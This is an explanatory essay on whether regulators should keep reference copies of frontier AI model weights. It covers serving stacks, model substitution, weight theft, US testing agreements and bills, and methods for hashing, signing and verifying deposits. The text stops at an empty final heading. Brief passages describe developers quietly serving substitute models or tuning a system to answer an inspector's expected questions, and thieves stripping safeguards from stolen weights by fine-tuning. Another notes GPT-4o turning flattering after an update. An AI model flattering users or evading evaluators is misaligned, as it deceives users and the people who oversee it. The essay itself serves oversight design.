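# Should regulators hold copies of frontier AI model weights?

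## What model weights are and why a regulator might want a copy

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A government that tests such a model and approves it for public use may want to keep a copy, mainly of its weights. Weights are the learned numbers that, with the code that runs them, determine what the model outputs. A reference copy is a stored copy of the weights that officials tested or approved, kept for later comparison or testing. It would let a regulator go back to the exact model it approved, but it would also add one more place someone could steal the model from.

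### Weights and the serving stack

An AI model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output, and its weights determine what that output will be. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes weights as numerical values that the model learns during training. Training software adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. When a language model answers a question, the program converts the text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights many times, and uses the result to choose the next fragment of a word. It repeats this process for each fragment that follows. The weights are stored in a file and work only with a program built to match their structure.

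A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put online for anyone to download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each they would take up 5.6 terabytes, but *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, by the software developer Willison (2026), gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes. The download is smaller because Moonshot rounds the weights to fit a compact number format called MXFP4, which uses only about half a byte per weight (hfviewer, *Kimi K3, previewed*, 2026). Developers do this to save memory and money, sometimes with a small loss of quality. The same model can therefore exist as several different files, and a regulator that wants a copy has to specify which one.

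People who use a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, don't handle these files. They send text to a service and receive text back. Everything between the user and the weights is called the serving stack. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) includes in it the system prompts (standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation), the retrieval software that looks up documents, the misuse classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, the settings that control how the model generates text, and the hardware. Routing software may also send different users to different versions of the model.

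Changes in these layers can alter a model's behaviour while the weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations, and a new line in the system prompt had told the model to keep its answers short. That line lowered two models' scores by 3% on one evaluation, though several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A regulator with a perfect copy of the weights could have confirmed that they matched the ones in use and still missed all three changes. A useful deposit, the package that a developer hands over, therefore has to include the weights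 and everything else needed to run the model as the regulator tested it.

### Hashes and escrow

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. If any part of the file changes, even one digit of one weight, the hash changes, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. SHA-256, a standard method, produces a hash of 32 bytes, or 64 characters written out, whatever the size of the file. The 2-terabyte model is more than 60 billion times larger than its hash.

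Conventional software security relies on hashes. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of an audit of firmware, the software built into a device. The auditor records the hash of the version examined, and anyone with a copy of the firmware can later check whether the audit applies to it. A hash is also useless to a thief. But nobody can run, question or test a model with only its hash.

Escrow is an older and broader idea in which one party deposits something with a custodian, who may release or use it only under agreed conditions. For example, a customer that depends on a supplier's software may insist that the supplier deposit the source code with an outside agent, who hands it over if the supplier goes out of business. For AI weights, the custodian could be the regulator itself, a government safety institute, a national laboratory or a private agent. The conditions matter as much as the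 choice of custodian, since officials might be allowed to use the copy only after a serious incident or whenever they like.

### How an approved model and a served model can differ

Suppose a developer submits a model called Heron to a regulator. The regulator tests it, finds that it reliably refuses to help with chemical weapons, and approves it in March. In May, a journalist shows that the public service, still called Heron on its website, now answers questions that the model refused during the tests. The regulator needs to find out what changed.

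The developer may have swapped the model on purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a company selling access to a large model can quietly serve a smaller one, or a heavily rounded version of the same one, and keep the savings in computing costs. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a dishonest service that sends only a small share of its requests to the cheaper substitute, which still saves money and leaves most answers unchanged. Both papers take the position of a customer or auditor who sees only a service's answers, and neither is evidence that a leading developer has cheated a regulator. A developer in Heron's position would also have a motive that an ordinary seller lacks, because approval may depend on the test results. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the hardest version of this case, in which the developer tunes the new system to give the old answers to the questions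 it expects an inspector to ask.

A model's answers can also change by accident. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three bugs in its infrastructure had degraded Claude's answers. The company runs Claude on three families of chips, each of which needs its own adjustments. In a passage that Willison quotes, it admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". If a developer can miss a fault of this kind in its own tests, a regulator who checks occasionally from outside could easily miss it too.

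Routine updating is the most ordinary explanation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) observes that developers update large commercial models continually and often replace old versions without notice. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o became noticeably more flattering after a training update. OpenAI reversed the change within four days. The model kept its name throughout, and researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

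Ristea and Mavroudis also measured how much changes behind a fixed model name. OpenAI has attached to some of its responses a code that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, the two researchers repeatedly sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 of these codes. The name with the fewest different codes, a dated version that OpenAI presents as fixed, returned 37, and the name with the most returned 223. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, and new server software or hardware could change it, so these counts do not prove that any weights changed. They do mean that a regulator could not use the code to establish that Heron was the same model in May as in March.

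Most such changes are harmless, and many are improvements. A regulator would not want to stop a developer from repairing a filter or buying new chips, but it cannot tell which changes undo the basis of its approval. Ristea and Mavroudis see two fallbacks, both burdensome: the regulator can repeat its tests on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has changed, or it can treat every use of the service as possibly a use of an uncertified system.

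### Four purposes of a held copy

The simplest use for a copy of the weights is to check whether the served model is the approved one. A regulator with access to the developer's servers can do this without a copy. It records the hash of Heron's file in March, and in May an inspector calculates the hash of the file on the servers and compares the two. This check fails if the inspected file is not the one that answers the public, so someone has to verify that it is. A working copy becomes valuable when the regulator can see only the service's answers. In *API-TAIL*, an auditor who has the weights runs the approved model over any text the service returned and calculates how likely that model was to produce each successive word, which can't be done with a hash. A long run of improbable words suggests that the service is using a different model.

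Retesting, however, always requires weights that somebody can run. After the journalist's discovery, the regulator may want to put the same questions to the March version to learn whether its own tests missed the problem or the problem appeared later. If a better test is developed in the autumn, the regulator may want to run that on the March version too. Reuel and colleagues point out that repeating research on a commercial model depends on continued access to it after newer versions have replaced it, and that someone may have to maintain compatible hardware and software. The developer, rather than the government, could keep the March version and run it on request. An inspector who could see which file was running could use the hash from March to detect a substitution. But the regulator would then be relying on the developer not to lose or delete the model.

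Preserving evidence falls between these two. If a dispute over Heron reaches a court in two years, the hash can establish that the file before the court is the one the regulator tested. It cannot restore a file that no longer exists, so someone has to keep the weights. The case of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows what an investigation can lack without a preserved copy. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action, yet according to Ristea and Mavroudis it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which one the company later deployed to fix the problem. A copy from the day of approval would have settled this only if the approved version was at fault. When the harm comes from a later update,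 investigators need that update, along with the prompts, filters and logs from the day in question. A deposit meant as evidence would therefore need a new copy after every significant change, which is much more work than a single handover in March.

The remaining purpose is to keep a service running if its developer fails. Software escrow traditionally serves this purpose, but running the service would take the weights, the serving stack, enough computers to handle the public's requests, and people who know how to operate them. A hash would not help. This purpose also fits poorly with the others. Hospitals or businesses that had come to depend on Heron would want its latest version, ready to start within days, whereas a safety regulator wants the version it approved, kept in secure storage and rarely accessed. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities might even prefer that the service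 stop. Continuity is therefore a weak reason for a safety regulator to hold a copy, though it may be a good reason for customers to arrange an escrow of their own.

### Why nobody can undo a theft of weights

A company can make a stolen list of passwords worthless by resetting them, but it has no equivalent way to disable stolen weights. Every copy of the file keeps working exactly as the original does.

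Someone who steals a model's weights needs little else to run it. The research organisation RAND (2024) names two other requirements, enough computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. An expert might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Prices have changed since then, but weights are worth stealing because the thief avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the model.

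Stolen weights come without most of the developer's protections. Misuse classifiers and monitoring are separate software that runs on the developer's own machines, and a thief has no reason to rebuild them. The model's trained habit of refusing some requests is part of the weights, but a thief could remove it. NTIA notes that hostile users can remove the safeguards from deliberately published models by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, treats the risks of stolen weights as similar to those of published ones, except that stolen weights may lack all the mitigations that accompany a deliberate release. It adds that closed models are, on average,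 more capable than open ones.

Model weights, like any other file, cannot be recalled once people have copies. A website can delete its copy, which will stop casual users, but this does not remove copies that people have already saved or passed on. If the developer of a closed model discovers a dangerous flaw, it can correct the flaw for every user at once, but it cannot correct a copy on someone else's computer.

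So far, weights are known to have left developers' control only through leaks and deliberate releases. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the leading models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its references point to a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Regulators can therefore only infer what a thief would do with a closed frontier model, but the leaks have already shown that the file cannot be recovered.

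The harm from losing a copy falls with time. The same assessment estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best models that anyone can download. Once a freely available model can do what the stolen one does, the thief gains much less from the theft. Losing a reference copy is therefore most dangerous in its first months, when the public is most likely to be using the model and the regulator is most likely to want to check it. This problem does not arise when developers publish their models' weights, because a regulator can download them like anyone else. RAND sees no further value in guarding particular copies of those weights.

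## Proposals and existing arrangements that put weights in government hands

Government institutes already test new closed frontier models for days or weeks around their release, and an American nuclear weapons laboratory runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer for its own research. A reference copy would differ from both because the government would keep the tested weights after the tests ended. No public record shows the US or British government keeping such a copy of a closed model, though a classified arrangement could exist. Two bills in the US Senate would let officials demand weights, but the clauses that create this power do not specify how long officials could keep them.

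### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that evaluators can measure what the models can do without them.

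NIST's announcement does not mention weights, and evaluators can do most of this work over a private connection while the weights stay with the developer. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which could involve a transfer, since a government network with no link to the developer's servers could run a model only if somebody first loaded the weights onto it. But officials with security clearances could instead work in a secure room at the developer's site, and NIST has not explained which arrangement it means. Even if CAISI kept every model it tested, a version without safeguards would be a poor reference for what the public uses and more dangerous if it leaked.

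How much an evaluator can learn without a copy of the weights depends on the kind of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguish three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send questions and read answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations, and white-box access opens everything, including the weights. The levels overlap in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a developer can offer some grey-box and white-box tools through an interface without handing over the weights. An evaluator might use these tools to examine the model's internal signals or fine-tune it. They also want outside evaluators to keep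 access to superseded models, which would allow retesting without a deposit of the weights.

Actual access is usually much narrower. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that the institute assessed between 2023 and 2025. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute describes automated question sets, tasks for AI agents, probing by human experts, and studies of whether people perform a task better with a model's help. The tests take from a few days to several weeks, depending on their depth. The institute can do all of this through a developer's interface, and there is no public evidence that it holds the weights of any closed model.

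The institute also thought the science was too young for its evaluations to certify that a system is safe. CAISI's agreements likewise provide for evaluation and feedback, but CAISI does not approve or reject models under them. So neither body currently approves a version of a model that a reference copy could preserve.

Both bodies rely on developers to take part voluntarily. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute access beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and Anthropic had not publicly explained why. If developers can refuse even a few days of testing, they can also refuse to deposit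 their weights permanently.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The US government tried to make early access more systematic in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

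The same section directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The framework must include appropriate requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property protection, as well as limits on use and disclosure. A custody agreement would need to cover most of the same subjects. However, the order does not contain the word "weights" or any duty to return or destroy a copy.

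The timing is also wrong for a reference copy, because the 30 days come before a model reaches even its first outside users. Heron's regulator needed the March version in May, long after this access would have ended.

Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new AI models, so an agency could not use it to require developers to deposit weights before release. This restriction applies only to the order's section on frontier models. Elsewhere, the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including whatever the Defense Production Act gives the president. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to join, and that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems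 could make those systems a target for attackers.

The administration finished the framework in August 2026 but did not release it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, only participating companies would receive the details. Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from people briefed at White House meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop*. By their account, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models, and it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, it would limit employees' access to the models and require high-security storage and detailed logs of who used them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to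 release.

The storage requirement suggests that a copy of the weights would leave the developer's ordinary systems, since a government that only sent questions to a company's servers would have nothing to store. But the sources did not tell Axios who would run the high-security environments, and a developer might be allowed to provide its own, so it is unknown whether the government would receive the weights. The sources also did not describe any plan to keep a model after its review. If the government did keep one, a version close to release would make a better reference copy than an early one.

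Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies. The text was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's clause against mandatory licensing. Until the government publishes the terms, nobody outside the process can check whether a developer that volunteers a model gets every copy back.

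### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps maintain the US nuclear arsenal, has gone further than any of the testing bodies is known to have. On 30 January 2025, OpenAI and the government announced a deal to put one of the company's reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* lists Microsoft as its partner in the installation and the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories as the users.

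Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on that network. The lab planned to use Venado to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, among other subjects. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reported that the move gave the model access to some of the country's most sensitive scientific data on nuclear weapons.

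The announcements mention models but not weights. However, o3 was running on Venado's own chips, so the machine must have held its weights. OpenAI has not published o3's weights, so this is a case of a government computer holding a closed developer's weights. Los Alamos could accept them because it already had a suitable machine, with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. A regulator without such equipment could store the weights but not run the model.

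The laboratory uses o3 for research. It has no reason to keep an outdated version once OpenAI offers a better one, and it isn't checking whether ChatGPT's users receive the same model. Neither its own announcement nor the version from the National Nuclear Security Administration, *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), explains whether OpenAI can recall the weights, who may copy them, or what happens to them when o3 is replaced. The installation is good evidence that a developer will sometimes trust a government site with its weights, but weaker evidence that developers would accept a regulator as custodian. OpenAI chose this partner, knew how its model would be used, and stood to gain from the relationship, whereas a regulator might use its copy to prove that the company had broken the rules.

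### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the US Senate. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to take part.

Section 3 limits the bill to AI systems whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system, selling it or otherwise giving access to it outside the developer's custody, including by publishing it for anyone to download.

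Section 4 would let the Secretary obtain weights. If the Secretary asked, each developer would have to provide the materials and information necessary to carry out the programme. These may include the system's code, training data, weights, "interface engine or other implementation", and details of its architecture and training. They would make up most of a useful deposit, although a regulator would not need the training data to run the model. A developer might argue that supervised access on its own servers was enough, but the duty to "provide to the Secretary" suggests a transfer.

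The same section prohibits anyone from deploying a covered system without complying. The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

Under Section 5, the Department would use the materials to offer "standardized and classified testing", including attempts to break through a model's safeguards. It would have 90 days to set up the programme and would give each participant a formal report on the risks it found. Within 360 days, it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. It would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, which could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

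The bill sets no minimum standard of performance, so a developer whose model performed badly could still release it if the developer had taken part in the programme and handed over what the Secretary requested. The bill also doesn't require the Department to compare the weights it receives with the ones later in use, or require developers to send a new copy after each update. In Heron's case, the Department might have had the March weights in storage when the journalist's story appeared in May, but no procedure for using them.

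The more serious omissions in S. 2938 concern the Department of Energy's own conduct. The bill sets no security standard for stored weights. Classified testing implies a protected site, but not rules on how many copies officials may make, who may open them or who must be told of a theft. No clause requires the Department to return or destroy the weights after testing, or even when the programme ends. The Secretary may request only what the programme needs, but no clause limits what officials may do with the weights once they have them. This gap matters more at the Department than it would at most regulators, because the Department oversees Los Alamos and 16 other national laboratories. The bill would not stop it from passing weights received for testing to a laboratory that wanted them for research, though other federal laws might.

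*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) is a favourable analysis of the bill from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the premature development of superintelligence. The author, writing in a personal capacity, welcomes a rule that would keep the most advanced systems from the public until officials have essentially all the information about them. The author expects this to build expertise inside the government, set a precedent for compulsory evaluation and make the United States more credible in international negotiations. The author also identifies two main gaps. The bill does not address how the United States could gain assurance about superintelligence projects abroad, and it does not require disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a system internally.

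The bill may apply slightly more broadly than this reading suggests. It defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run, and the Secretary can request materials even if no release is planned. The Department could therefore argue that it is entitled to the weights of a finished system that a company uses only internally. It would have more trouble demanding anything before training, since the bill defines a covered system by the computing power already used to train it.

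Critics say the same power would slow the industry. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an article in Reason, a magazine sceptical of regulation, argues that companies would spend time and money on compliance that they could otherwise spend on keeping America's lead in AI. It quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The article also describes the programme as one of "testing and approval", which overstates the bill, since the Department would have no express power to reject a model. Ball's criticism is harder to dismiss, because the bill sets no deadline by which the Secretary must stop asking for materials, and a developer could not release its model until it had supplied them. Officials could therefore delay a release indefinitely without refusing it.

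Neither MIRI's analysis nor Reason's discusses what the Department would do with the weights after the tests. Someone who wants every frontier model tested before release might still object to the government keeping the weights permanently. A bill could require the tests and order officials to delete their copies afterwards.

### Two bills from July 2026

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, S. 5061, which would give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The access would include the weights and the configuration files, runtimes and software libraries needed to operate the model. Developers would have to provide it without being asked, whereas under S. 2938 an official must request it. A developer that failed to comply would have seven days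 to withdraw the model and give the NSA access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

The NSA could not block a release under this bill. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), described the result as a compulsory checkpoint without a formal licence. The agency would share security guidance that developers could ignore, and the bill has no provision for testing that takes longer than 21 days. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session, but advised developers to prepare for the "secure transfer of sensitive model assets".

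Warner's bill pays somewhat more attention to security than S. 2938. Testing would take place in a secure facility, and the NSA could restrict what researchers published to protect companies' proprietary information. But the bill would also open the facility to operators of critical infrastructure, their software suppliers, independent experts and other federal agencies. These groups would all have reason to test a powerful model before criminals could use it, but admitting them would give the NSA more people whose access it had to control. The section that creates these duties does not require the agency to return or delete the weights after release. The bill would also set up a public registry that recorded which models existed but did not keep copies of them.

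The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the House of Representatives the same month, relies on inspection instead. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could demand timely access to the records, staff, systems and other information it reasonably needed. The term "systems" is broad enough to let a verifier examine a model's weights at the developer's site when an assessment called for it. The developer could impose reasonable security rules if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

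A separate annual audit would apply to a wider group of large developers and give them more explicit control, letting them require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to copy, keep or remove materials. The government would receive reports and, on request, the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials. These provisions do not require anyone to deposit weights with the government, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office, which covers the whole bill, lists no such requirement. The bill mostly treats weights as something for developers to guard, and would require them to report a theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. LegiScan's tracking page for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925 and shows that it was referred to two House committees.

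Officials could use two of the bill's other powers more easily if they had a reference copy of the model. The bill would let them order a new assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one, which might require the exact model the verifier examined. Developers and verifiers would have to keep the materials supporting each report for at least five years, but the bill does not specify whether those materials include the weights. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would by default cover any new model made by modifying its weights. If the developer then released a suspiciously similar product under another name, officials would have to establish its origin without a copy of the suspended model for comparison.

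## How a copy would be deposited, checked, locked and opened

Both Senate bills would let the agency that received the weights decide most of how to handle them, including which files to demand, how to check them, where to keep them and who could use them. The agency could borrow most of the technical methods, since developers of open models already package and sign weights for public download, and cryptographers have long known how to divide a key among several people. Heron's approval in March is an example of the whole process, from handing over the copy to destroying it.

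### What the developer hands over

Training produces a series of checkpoints (saved states of the weights), and the regulator needs the one its evaluators tested. To run that checkpoint as they did, the regulator also needs the other parts listed in this table.

| Part of the deposit | What it does | What a retest would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested checkpoint | Holds the weights as they stood during the tests | The model itself |
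| Reduced-precision versions | Hold rounded weights, which cost less to run | Errors that come from the rounding |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered word fragments and back | Any sensible answer, since the model would receive the wrong numbers |
| Configuration | Describes the model's structure and sets how random its answers are | The right structure, or the same mix of answers |
| Adapters | Add small sets of extra weights for a particular product | Whatever the extra training changed, possibly including refusals |
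| Inference code | Runs the calculations on the chips | Faults that arise in the code |
| System prompts and chat template | Give standing instructions and lay out the conversation | Behaviour that depends on the instructions or layout |
| Filters and routing | Block some requests and choose which model answers | Blocked requests, and answers from other models |

The small files can matter a great deal. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, on vLLM, a free program for serving models. Many of the test's 4,000 requests required the model to call a tool, such as a search function. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the engineer, using Moonshot's published weights, got 218. Most of the failures came from a mismatch between vLLM and the chat template, which arranges a conversation in the form the model learned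 during training. vLLM had dropped one setting, so the prompt ended without the marker for the start of the model's reply. After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000.

Much of the remaining gap came from the "Enforcer", a component of Moonshot's service that the company had not published. It prevents the model from calling tools that the user has not offered. The service also corrects the labels on earlier tool calls before the model reads them. A regulator that received only the published files would have found faults that users of the official service never saw. Willison complains that developers of open models tend to release weights with only loose instructions for running them on a single platform, and a deposit would need much better instructions.

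A deposit would have to include the settings and tools behind each test result. The model card in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists the level of reasoning effort, the randomness settings and the software that connected the model to its tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Kimi K3 scored 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them. A regulator can't store the live web in a deposit, so evaluators would have to save whatever each search returned during the tests.

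Even a developer can struggle to recreate its own public service. When Anthropic investigated the complaints about Claude Code in 2026, two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce the bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The company promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version. A deposit should contain that version too, rather than a similar one from the developer's test systems. Even then, a custodian with one family of chips might never see a fault that appears only on another. InfoQ (2025) reported that the bugs that degraded Claude in 2025 arose in infrastructure, routing and compilation, the step that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip.

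Evaluators may also have tested a version of Heron with its safeguards removed. That version is more dangerous to store, so the regulator could keep only the hash and test results and leave the weights with the developer.

### Packing and signing the files

A hash depends on every byte in a file, including bytes that have no effect on the model, so the regulator has to specify the file format before anyone calculates a hash. One candidate is safetensors, a widely used format for weights. According to Hugging Face's *safetensors* documentation, each file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header, which lists every block of weights with its number format, shape and position. The weights follow without gaps. But the format lets a developer add spaces to the end of the header or put free-form notes inside it, so two files with identical weights can have different hashes. The simplest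 rule is to hash the files exactly as the evaluators used them and never re-save them in another layout.

The next step is a manifest, a list of every file in the package with its hash. OpenSSF Model Signing, an open standard for this purpose, appeared in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one digital signature covers the whole list, which can include weights, configuration files and tokenizers. The signature sits in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, adds that the signer can compute a root hash, a single fingerprint for the entire package. If the developer changed one line of Heron's system prompt, the root hash would change, and an official could use the manifest to trace the change to the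 file containing the prompt.

The developer signs the manifest with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Heron's developer would sign to confirm that it had submitted these files, and the evaluator would sign the same manifest to confirm that it had tested them. Neither could then swap a file without invalidating both signatures. CoSAI also provides for signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a particular test, which would tie Heron's results to Heron's files. A signature shows who made a claim, but the claim could still be false. CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. It also calls for a new signature for every rounded or fine-tuned version.

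Some companies already sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Sigstore's free signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is labelled an early, or "alpha", version. It can hash whole files or sections of files, but not the blocks of weights inside them, so it could not be used to identify the same weights if they were stored in a new layout.

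The custodian also has to protect itself from malicious code in the package. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that loading a safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code, as loading a file in the older pickle format could. This protection covers only the weights, and a model may come with other code. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* provides a current model's weights in safetensors, but its instructions for one popular software library tell the user to trust and run code that comes with the model. Frontier models often have unusual structures that standard software does not support, so deposits will probably contain custom code too. The custodian should open deposits on an isolated machine with no network connection.

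### Checking that the deposit is the tested model

Matching signatures would not help if the evaluators had tested different weights. The best time to calculate the hash is during the evaluation, just before the machine loads the weights. If the regulator runs the tests on its own computers, its staff can calculate the hash. If the tests take place at the developer's site, an inspector can watch and confirm that the hashed file is the one in use. Evaluators who only send questions over the internet have to trust the developer's hash. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes protected hardware that could hash the weights and code during evaluation and again during deployment, and estimates that the method is one to four years from being feasible.

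The custodian then has to check that the package is complete. It can use a hash to confirm that a file arrived intact, but not to detect that the developer left a filter off the list. Someone has to load the deposit and repeat a sample of the original tests. The machine used must have no connection to the developer, whose servers might otherwise supply the missing part without anyone noticing. Commercial escrow agents sell a similar check for ordinary software.

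Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a public version of this exercise. Moonshot found that other companies' copies of its open models often performed worse than its own service, so it put together six checks. The first confirms the settings. Others include a five-minute test of image reading and a long mathematics test, which catches memory faults and rounding errors that short tests miss. All six took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each. A regulator would add questions about whatever it had approved the model for, such as refusing to help with chemical weapons. Repeating the tests that relied on human experts would be expensive.

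The answers will rarely match word for word, even when the deposit is perfect. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. AI services process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can affect the order of the additions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a model that continues "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another. Once one word differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

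*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and group size. The model always chose the most probable next word fragment, so the variation did not come from deliberate randomness. With weights in a common 16-bit format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. A regulator that tested Heron on one kind of chip and checked the deposit on another could therefore see a worrying difference even if the two models were identical.

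It can deal with this by agreeing on a tolerance in advance. Suppose Heron refused 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests in March, and the custodian puts 400 similar requests to the deposit. A faithful copy should refuse about 392 and would seldom refuse fewer than 385 by chance. If it refused only 370, the custodian should look for a missing file or a different model. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes software that gives identical output on every run. Evaluators could also use such software to record answers to a few dozen questions, which the deposit would have to reproduce exactly on the same hardware. The software is usually slower, but this hardly matters for so few questions.

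### Splitting the key

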